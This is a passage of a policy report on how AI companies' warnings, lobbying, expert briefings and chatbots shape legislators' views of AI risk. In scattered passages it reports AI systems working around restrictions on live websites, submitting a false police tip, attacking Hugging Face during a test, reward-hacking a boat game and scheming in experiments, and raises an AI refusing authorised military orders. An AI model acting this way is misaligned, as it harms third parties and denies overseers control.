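He was responding to a speech that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had just published. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) said he was optimistic about making AI work for people but also "deeply afraid". He described today's systems as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", almost the opposite of what Altman had told the Senate about GPT-4. He recalled that in 2016, when he worked at OpenAI, researchers there trained a program to win a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points.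 The program learned to circle a high-scoring barrel forever, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. Clark saw no real difference between that boat and a language model that pursues a confusing measure of helpfulness. He urged the public to force companies like his to publish more about job losses, child safety and misaligned systems.

Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company,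 as Nolan (2025) described in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

Anthropic's chief executive gave the fullest answer a week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. The law would apply to Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year, but not to small startups. Amodei added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of startups as customers, and that it would have preferred a single federal standard but couldn't wait for Congress.

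This answers the complaint about startups quite well, at least for SB 53, but it doesn't rule out subtler advantages. A duty to publish safety protocols adds little work for a company that already publishes them, and may burden a less careful competitor more. Suspicious readers could also quote Clark's observation that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". But if Anthropic was trying to win over the federal government by frightening it, it was not succeeding. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that Amodei was in Washington that December trying to mend relations with the White House, and was also meeting senators from both parties.

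Sacks's critics can make the same argument against him, since venture capitalists gain when the startups they invest in face fewer rules. If an interest in the outcome disqualifies a speaker, it disqualifies both men. A company's motive also doesn't determine whether a rule is needed. Makers of fire doors profit from fire regulations, but those regulations still address a real danger.

Senators were discussing regulatory capture long before Sacks raised it. When Peter Welch, a Democrat, asked witnesses in 2023 how a new agency might go wrong, Altman said that rules should be strictest for OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, because a burden his company could handle might be too much for a smaller one. Marcus named regulatory capture outright. Hawley thought that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He and Sacks both distrusted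 rules that suit large companies, but only Sacks was complaining about too much regulation. Hawley proposed letting anyone harmed by AI sue the companies.

### Alarm

People find a company's warning about its own product more convincing than a boast, because the company appears to be speaking against its interest. Dick Durbin, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023, said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", and summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again".

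Three years later, the question had become blunter. On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and companies that use AI. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, accepted that AI was "not going anywhere", then asked for a yes or no on whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he also told the members that the government should seriously fund safety research, because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work".

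Participants at the roundtable were alarmed about different things. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. A developer might describe such a refusal as evidence that its safeguards work, but to McGuire it would mean that the armed forces had lost control of their own equipment. A company's promise that its systems will refuse harmful requests will therefore reassure some legislators and frighten others.

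Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, distrusted Congress at least as much as he distrusted the companies. He had no faith that it would put "common sense guardrails" in place, and pictured the house on fire in ten years. Spencer Overton, a law professor on the panel, told the members that their constituents were relying on them, not companies, for protection. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican who heard the same panel as Frost, compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms.

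Some policymakers are alarmed when people dismiss the risks of AI. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is studying machine learning, was asked about existential risks in an early 2024 interview, published as FedScoop's *Leading AI-focused congressman on legislative prospects for the tech*. He said he did not yet know how real they were. Many people in the industry had told him that the risks were not real, that AGI was very far off, or that someone could always unplug the machine, but he said he refused to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously".

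Beyer has a point, because reassurance from someone who has looked hard for a danger and not found it is worth more than reassurance from someone who never looked. By the same reasoning, a calm statement from a company that spends heavily on safety research should count for more than one from a company that thinks the subject is silly, though Beyer did not say this. He later told Annandale Today, a local news site in Virginia, that he was getting "ever more scared" and that the race to be first in AI might be a race to be first to lose control. Yet in the 2024 interview he had been sceptical of a new federal agency for AI, and had wanted to start with three to five of the hundred or so bills that members had already introduced.

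### How far a warning should change a legislator's mind

The replies to hype and capture both depend on how much a warning proves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the danger is serious ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is seriously dangerous, and then hears a chief executive warn about it. Many chief executives would give such a warning either way, out of caution or for publicity, so suppose a warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is serious. These numbers are invented, and another legislator could defend different ones. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 100 would be seriously dangerous. If chief executives warn about 60% of the dangerous ones and 40% of the others,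 they will give 60 justified warnings and 360 unjustified ones. The legislator can't tell which kind they have heard, so their estimate should rise to 60 in 420, or about 14%.

Now suppose an employee instead resigns to give the warning, and forfeits equity by doing so. Few people would do this for publicity, so assume it happens with 5% of the dangerous technologies and 1% of the others. Among 1,000 technologies, that makes 5 justified resignations and 9 unjustified ones, so the legislator's belief that the danger is serious should rise from 10% to 5 in 14, or about 36%. A warning that requires a sacrifice deserves much more weight than one that doesn't, but the legislator should still think the danger is probably not serious.

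If the chief executive and the employee were persuaded by the same arguments in the same office, the second warning adds little to the first. Someone who hears both and multiplies the two ratios will then get an estimate that is too high, about 45%.

The 36% figure is also too high if the legislator learned of the resignation from the news. In a company with thousands of employees, some will resign in protest whether or not the danger is serious. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, each with a 0.5% chance of resigning in protest if the danger is serious and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. Any one employee is still five times as likely to resign if the danger is serious. But the chance that at least one of the 2,000 resigns is almost 100% if the danger is serious and about 86% if it isn't, so news that somebody has resigned should raise the legislator's belief only from 10% to about 11%. The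 number of resignations is more informative, because the expected number is about ten if the danger is serious and two if it isn't. A legislator should therefore ask how many people have left and how many colleagues with the same information have stayed.

Giving up equity shows that a person believes what they say, but the legislator also needs to know whether such people tend to be right. Companies founded on worries about AI probably attract people who were already worried. If those employees would fear the technology just as much if it were safe, their fear is not evidence of danger, and the legislator should stay at 10%. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. It matters whether he saw something there that outsiders could not, or was persuaded by arguments that anybody can read. If he was persuaded by the arguments, a legislator would do better to evaluate them directly than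 to judge his credibility.

The anonymous House Democrat may have started with a much lower estimate of the danger. Evidence that is five times as likely if the danger is serious as if it is not would raise an initial belief of one in a thousand to only about one in two hundred. Two legislators can therefore agree on how trustworthy a witness is and still disagree widely about the danger after the testimony. More witnesses of the same kind would probably not resolve the disagreement, but explaining why the danger is plausible in the first place might.

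A developer's mission statement is weak evidence of how it will behave, because the company loses little by ignoring it. A promise is better evidence if the company would lose a lot by breaking it.

### Testing assurances instead of trusting them

Policymakers can test a developer's assurance by asking who would bear the loss if it proved wrong. In 2023 Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator, asked Altman, "if I'm harmed by it, can I sue you?" Altman said that this was beyond his legal expertise, though he agreed that companies should have clear responsibility. He also said yes when Graham asked whether an agency should be able to issue and revoke licences. Writing either liability or revocable licences into law would have given senators better evidence of OpenAI's confidence in its products than the company's description of its testing did.

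Legislators can also ask about a particular failure. In September 2026 Hawley wrote to Altman about the attack on Hugging Face, which an OpenAI model had carried out during a test that July. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Hawley asked 16 questions, set a 1 October deadline and announced that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate. He called both the test and OpenAI's reported failure to act on what it discovered "reckless". Questions about what employees knew, and when, have factual answers, unlike questions about whether a company is responsible.

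The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has stronger powers than a senator who writes to a company. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry it began that summer. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that Anthropic thought the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

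The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can ask whether a company did what it told its customers it was doing, without deciding whether AI might escape human control. If a company falsely claims "We test every model before release", that could be deceptive even if the model turns out to be harmless. "We aim to benefit humanity" is much harder to disprove, so this kind of inquiry may lead companies to replace precise promises with vague ones. It is also less suited to a model that a laboratory keeps for itself, because no customer has bought it. The FTC can issue a subpoena to gather evidence without having found that anyone broke the law.

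On 9 October 2026, Anthropic itself reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of the cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

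In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police were angry that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it, a delay they called "unacceptable". They were judging the company by how quickly it noticed a mistake. This is a good test of an assurance about oversight, because a developer that takes two months to spot a harmless false tip might take as long to spot something worse.

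The report also counts in Anthropic's favour. A company that wanted only to look safe would have had reasons to keep quiet, and suspending internet access hinders researchers who need to test what models do online. But the FTC had already begun its inquiry into safety incidents, so outsiders can't tell how much of the candour was voluntary. If legislators treat every disclosure as a scandal, companies that look for problems will seem more dangerous than companies that don't, but if they treat disclosure as sufficient, companies can admit problems without changing what they do. A legal duty to report incidents by a deadline would reduce both risks, because reporting would become routine and failing to report would be an offence.

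### When developers ask for rules

Altman asked the Senate for regulation in 2023 and was still asking in June 2026, when he toured Capitol Hill to promote OpenAI's latest plan for federal oversight, which included mandatory review of models. The day before, President Trump had signed an order suggesting, but not requiring, that companies share new models with the government for 30 days before release. OpenAI also wanted Congress to build on existing state laws, which Semafor described as a notable departure from earlier Republican attempts to override them. Semafor reported a commercial motive too, citing a person familiar with the industry's thinking who said companies were growing impatient because states were getting ahead of any federal law.

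OpenAI went further on 9 September, the day after Coxon's warning. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. According to LaCasse, Lehane also supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". OpenAI emailed congressional offices that day, urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation".

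Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, took such calls at face value. "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated," he told Solender, and he blamed the Republican Speaker of the House for the delay. But the industry has never agreed on what regulation it wants. In 2023 OpenAI favoured a new agency that would license the most capable models. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified alongside Altman, asked for rules on particular uses of AI and told an incredulous Graham that no new agency was necessary. Both companies could truthfully say they supported regulation, and each had asked for a kind that suited its business. A legislator could test that support by asking a company which rules it would accept beyond those it already follows.

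Other members were warier. Semafor found that Republican populists such as Hawley were reluctant to give AI companies anything that looked like a win, while many Democrats preferred to wait until after the November election, when they might have more control over the final law. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, replied "It's June" when asked whether Congress could pass something that year. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who was drafting a bill with a Republican colleague, was similarly distrustful but wanted Congress to act. She argued that doing nothing would leave "a couple of powerful private companies" to set the rules.

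Suspicion of the companies can therefore delay a law as well as strengthen one. A company also risks little by calling for legislation that probably won't pass. OpenAI's support would be more convincing if it continued after legislators drafted a specific bill with penalties.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman moved from rules about safety to limits on capability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but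 argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful actions and need not improve its predictions of text.

Legislators can see from the exchange that two leading companies are willing to discuss limits but can't agree on how to measure them. The proposed limits would be an agreement among laboratories, like the voluntary White House Accord that companies had signed in September, so Congress would have no vote on them. A statute would need a threshold that a court could apply. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator, had asked Altman for one in 2023. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used to train a model, but a list of dangerous capabilities would be more accurate. When Ossoff asked which capabilities,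 Altman offered to follow up with his office. When pressed, he named manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create new biological agents.

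## How briefings, lobbying and expert evidence reach lawmakers

Altman offered to follow up with Senator Ossoff's office about dangerous capabilities. His answer would have gone to aides who cover many subjects besides AI. What a legislator learns about AI risk depends partly on how much time their aides have and who else sends them information.

### Few staff and many messages

García Martínez, who briefs parliamentarians for ControlAI, reports that British MPs typically employ three to five people, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four staff. Peers often have less help, and some have none. Most of the aides García Martínez met knew little about AI. Many wanted to learn more but said they had no time.

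Congress has more staff, but also a great deal to read. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* that Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, which is about 150,000 for each member, or 400 a day. Committee staff are about 40% smaller than in 1980, and Congress's three research and analysis agencies have lost 45% of their in-house expertise since the mid-1970s. Noveck, who is New Jersey's chief AI strategist, wanted Congress to use AI to sort public comments, so she had a reason to stress the strain. Even so, committees with fewer staff will depend more on outsiders for technical advice.

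Some outside experts join congressional staff as fellows. Wagstaff worked on machine learning at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for almost two decades, then advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024 (*What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, 2026). An adviser with this background can tell a senator when a company's answer is evasive, but only until the fellowship ends and in just one of 535 congressional offices.

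Lawmakers' offices can lack basic knowledge about AI and the laws that apply to it. García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes an American advocate who met people in at least five congressional offices in December 2024 who were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later, the head of a district office asked the same advocate for material explaining what a data center is. These anecdotes come from one campaigner, and meetings with offices that already know the basics are less likely to be remembered and retold.

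### What company lobbyists supply

Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid 324 federal lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. That is about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress. The first-quarter total was 307, including 88 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta, Fortune (2026) reported. These companies also lobby on subjects such as privacy and antitrust, so the totals overstate their lobbying on AI.

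Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million. These figures exclude election spending, which Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts at more than $180 million.

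A lobbyist can influence an office by being useful. An aide with a hearing in a few days needs someone to explain a clause, supply figures and suggest wording, and a company's lobbyist will do all of this for free. Even if everything the lobbyist says is accurate, the aide will hear much more about a rule's costs to companies that employ lobbyists than about its benefits to people who don't. Several MPs and aides told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks.

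Lobbyists want different things from lawmakers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists discussed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards with members of both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Industries threatened by AI also lobby. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2025, and that a society of composers and publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

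Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But a lawmaker's office that hears from Anthropic, Nvidia and the record labels has heard from three commercial interests, none of which is likely to argue for a halt to building more capable systems.

In Britain, AI companies, many of them American, concentrate on ministers, who have to publish their meetings. From October 2024 to December 2025, ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry. The technology department accounted for 314 of these, or about five a week. These counts come from an evaluation of ControlAI that lgonza (2026) and a co-author published on the Effective Altruism Forum. They put the ratio of industry to non-industry voices at that department at 8.7 to 1. Their counts of 314 industry and 28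 non-industry meetings give a ratio of about 11 to 1, so they may have classified some meetings in more than one way, but industry had far more meetings on either figure. Backbench MPs don't have to disclose such meetings, so nobody can calculate the same ratio for them.

### Asking the chatbot

Policymakers also consult AI systems. Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, and 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), this puts AI on a par with experts and web searches. Six in ten respondents use AI at least once a day, most often for background research (42%) or for writing and editing (40%). Daily use is more common among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%). The published figures don't separate legislators from agency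 officials, so it is unclear how many members of Congress use AI to inform their views.

Both chambers of Congress allow members and staff to use ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for official work, and the House also allows Claude. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half are in use, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and aides. In summer 2026, an aide to Rep. Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record of the annual defence bill, including the words "Claude responded". Another Republican aide said his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. In South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, state Senator Amber Hulse uses AI for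 policy research, speeches and bill drafting.

The conflict of interest is easiest to see in the choice of witnesses. If a committee asks ChatGPT who should testify about OpenAI, the company under scrutiny has trained the system that produces the list. The list could be biased without anyone intending it. AI companies publish a great deal of clear, easily found material about their own safety work, so a chatbot may draw on it heavily. Training might also bias a model towards its developer's approach to regulation, or against it if the developer overcorrected. An aide who checked every fact in the answer would still not notice that the chatbot had left out a good witness.

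Other interests can also influence chatbots' answers. In *AI in Advocacy*, slides from the lobbying firm McGuireWoods Consulting, Canter (2026) recommends "answer engine optimization", which means structuring an organisation's material so that AI systems cite it. Canter warns that if a client's perspective is missing from the sources a chatbot treats as authoritative, it will be missing from the answer. A lobbyist who succeeds at this can reach an aide who would not have agreed to meet them, and who may not realise that a lobbyist was involved.

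Chatbots may also give offices answers that match what the offices already believe. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems, gave language models the kind of prompts it expected German officials to write. In one test, the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer, but changing the named politician from a Social Democrat to a Christian Democrat reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* stresses that the tests were small and that similar changes often made no such difference. But guidance for officials often advises them to say whom a briefing is for. If the effect is common, a senator who doubts AI risk and a senator who fears it could each receive a memo confirming their opinion.

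People also form an impression of how powerful AI is by using chatbots. One British aide told García Martínez, in or before May 2025, that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and not even very good ones. It is hard to interest that person in superintelligence. Watching a 2026 model draft a competent amendment in seconds may make the warnings easier for an aide to believe, but probably not if the aide also catches it citing a bill that doesn't exist.

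Penta's survey, the Post's interviews and AlgorithmWatch's tests did not measure whether chatbots have changed any official's view of AI regulation, or whether chatbots' answers about AI regulation favour the companies that make them. Officials rarely release their prompts. The British government disclosed seven that Peter Kyle had written as technology secretary, then rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. His ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used any in his capacity as minister.

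Researchers could study AI models' answers without seeing anyone's prompts. They could ask every company's model the same questions about, say, liability for AI developers, and check whether each one favours its maker's position. This would show whether the answers were slanted, but not whether the slant had persuaded any legislator.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI briefs parliamentarians in person. It had no contacts in Parliament when it started in autumn 2024, but by mid-May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians and the rest only to their staff. MPs accounted for 42% of the total, peers for 35% and members of the devolved legislatures for 22%. Of the parliamentarians who attended, 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools like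 ChatGPT.

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. The adviser opens by showing the parliamentarian the 2023 Center for AI Safety statement rather than by claiming that AI could cause extinction, because a stranger making that claim would have to prove it. The adviser explains who Hinton and Bengio are and points out the heads of the AI companies among the signatories. Parliamentarians scan the list for names they know, and some remark that even Bill Gates is there. The adviser then asks what could be worrying these people.

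The adviser turns to the technology only after that. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI system learns from data, and its developers do not fully understand the result. Developers are also making these systems more autonomous. García Martínez cites a 2025 speech by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and experiments by Apollo Research in which models schemed, to show that loss of control is a respectable worry. The adviser points out that bridges, medicines and aircraft must pass safety tests before use, and asks why AI should be different. The adviser also uses polls and press cuttings to help show that constituents care. Finally, the adviser asks the parliamentarian to support a statement.

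García Martínez keeps about 80% of the pitch the same and experiments with the rest. For example, García Martínez now brings up practical next steps earlier because a parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

The pitch relies first on authority and then on explanation. That is sensible with a busy audience, but an MP could sign because of the names without following the argument about how AI systems learn. García Martínez tries to prevent this by using points simple enough to repeat, since colleagues and constituents will ask MPs why they signed. Asking those MPs a few questions a month later would show how much they remembered, but ControlAI's published accounts include no such results.

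### What the signatures show

About one in three of the parliamentarians whom ControlAI had met by May 2025 signed the statement, although staff and MPs who saw a draft had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters. According to García Martínez, the first ten were the hardest to get. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50, and faster after that, because signatories introduced colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and more constituents wrote in.

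The published totals allow a rough check. ControlAI had about 25 supporters by mid-May 2025 (one in three of 70) and passed 100 around December 2025. lgonza gives a total of 125 for 5 May 2026.

| Period | Supporters at the end | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to mid-May 2025 | about 25 | 4 |
| Mid-May to December 2025 | just over 100 | 11 |
| December 2025 to 5 May 2026 | 125 | 5 |

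Recruitment sped up in the second half of 2025, as García Martínez describes, but had slowed again by spring 2026. The easiest recruits may have already signed, or ControlAI may have moved on to other work, such as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The signature totals do not support García Martínez's statement in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

ControlAI reports all these figures itself, though the signatures are public and anyone can count them. Andrea (2026), who presented ControlAI's results for that first year or so, says that it began with cold outreach to all British lawmakers and that about half of those it briefs go on to support the campaign. But about 108 of García Martínez's 140 briefings were for members of the Commons or Lords or their staff, and the two houses have about 1,400 members. The success rate therefore covers less than 8% of Parliament,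 and only people who were willing to give ControlAI 45 minutes. Those who ignored the emails would probably be harder to convince.

The briefings may also account for fewer signatures than they seem to. lgonza's exact success rate is 48.5%, excluding people who signed without a meeting or before one began. The evaluation counts just over 160 meetings, which at that rate would yield about 80 signatures and leave about 45 of the 125 supporters who signed for another reason. lgonza attributes five to ten of these signatures to constituents' emails. If colleagues recruited most of the others, that would support García Martínez's account of how the campaign spread, but many signatories would never have heard the full explanation before they signed.

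No one knows how many parliamentarians would have spoken up about superintelligence without ControlAI. García Martínez acknowledges two other influences, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. ControlAI could have measured its effect fairly cheaply. Since it can't meet everyone at once, it could have randomly chosen which parliamentarians to invite in spring and which in autumn, then searched Hansard, the official record of debates, to see whether the spring group had raised the subject more often by the summer.

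There is disagreement about how much commitment a signature shows. lgonza rates it as high, and the first few signatories did risk looking foolish. But on extinction, signatories state only that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called the risk a global priority, which is true whatever the signatories themselves think of the risk. In the last sentence, they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, which was already in Labour's manifesto. The boldest claim, which comes between these two, is that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". A signature is therefore good evidence that a parliamentarian is willing to be associated with the issue, but weaker evidence that they expect AI to kill everyone or would vote for a ban.

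### An evaluation by allies, and the objection to donors

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources. They are not independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose all of this and invite criticism.

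Their closest comparison is Zero Hour, a small organisation that won the support of 246 parliamentarians for a climate and nature bill in about five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI won over 125 in 16 months, about twice the rate, on a subject far less familiar to Parliament. But the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months in 2011 and 2012. Only about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster are MPs, so the People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast. It had sympathetic newspapers and a large faction of MPs who already agreed with it.

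According to the evaluation, ControlAI has reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That figure seems to come from dividing all 125 supporters by the membership of the two Westminster houses, although 32 of them sit in the devolved legislatures. The 93 at Westminster are closer to 7% of its members. The comparison campaigns are all well known and relatively successful, so they set a demanding standard for speed but cannot show how often a list of signatures leads to a law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which started in 2005, won the Climate Change Act in 2008. It collected 412 MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion, but it also mobilised around 200,000 people to write to their MPs.

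The evaluation ends by recommending more funding for ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. It compares staff numbers but not budgets, so it does not estimate the cost of a signature. It also does not estimate how much a signature reduces the risk. Andrea's report ends with an appeal to donors too. A charity that has to raise money needs to show results, so it has a reason to publish its total number of signatories and less reason to publish how many people declined a meeting.

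Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that talk of extinction distracts policymakers from harm that AI already does. They also wrote that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories or from academics with industry funding, and that AI policy needs better science. Their point about funding applies to advocacy too. Donors who fear superintelligence pay for people to brief MPs about it, and an MP with four staff has time for only a limited number of 45-minute briefings. A tenant rejected for a flat by a biased algorithm probably has nobody to brief MPs on their behalf.

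ControlAI has about three people briefing British politicians, while ministers met the industry at least 530 times. That is a good reason not to single out ControlAI, but it doesn't help people facing risks that neither companies nor donors pay anyone to raise. More specialists employed by Parliament and Congress would help, because they could tell members about those risks.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other worries

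Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on 10,800 members of the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

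Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. An average rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one point and the rest not changing. The rise was 0.31 on a 10-point scale in the third experiment, but it was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without a correction three or four would probably have looked significant by chance.

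Reading about catastrophe mostly did not reduce people's concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines even raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. One result in the second experiment suggested distraction. People who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, though after correction the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051, with a cut-off of 0.05). The third, larger experiment found no such drop, but it had no British participants, so Britons could still react differently from Americans.

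The experiments are good evidence that a person can worry about both kinds of harm. They are much weaker evidence about legislatures, which have limited time. A committee that holds a hearing on superintelligence can't use the same morning for a hearing on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Present harms can also draw lawmakers' attention to AI. García Martínez found that deepfakes led some parliamentarians to want a deeper understanding of it.

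### Which messages work, and on whom

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which warnings would make them act. The survey, run on 20 and 21 October 2025, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

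The authors work for advocacy and policy organisations and a communications agency, and they want campaigners to talk about everyday harms. They write in the abstract that existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the results section it ranks fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether even the best would lead anyone to write to a legislator. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own as political. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message can lower a theme's ranking, as happened with mental health.

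These results are consistent with ControlAI's experience, because the survey gave people only a sentence or two, while the MPs got 45 minutes and a list of famous names. But ControlAI has never reported trying the same pitch with a statement that leaves out extinction, so its signatures don't show whether mentioning extinction helped or hurt.

Messages to the public may still reach legislators indirectly. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff used statistical models of changes over time to test whether public discussion of AI came before similar messages from US federal policymakers. It did for AI in general, but on AI ethics, policymakers followed the public only when the public was discussing the economic side. This order doesn't prove that public discussion influenced policymakers, but it suggests that a campaign about jobs would influence them more than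 one about fairness.

Experiments on officials are rarer. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. Some contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others contained expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background on the think tank. The messages also differed in whether they presented AI as a matter of ethics or of economic and technological competition. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links, and who registered for or attended a webinar that December.

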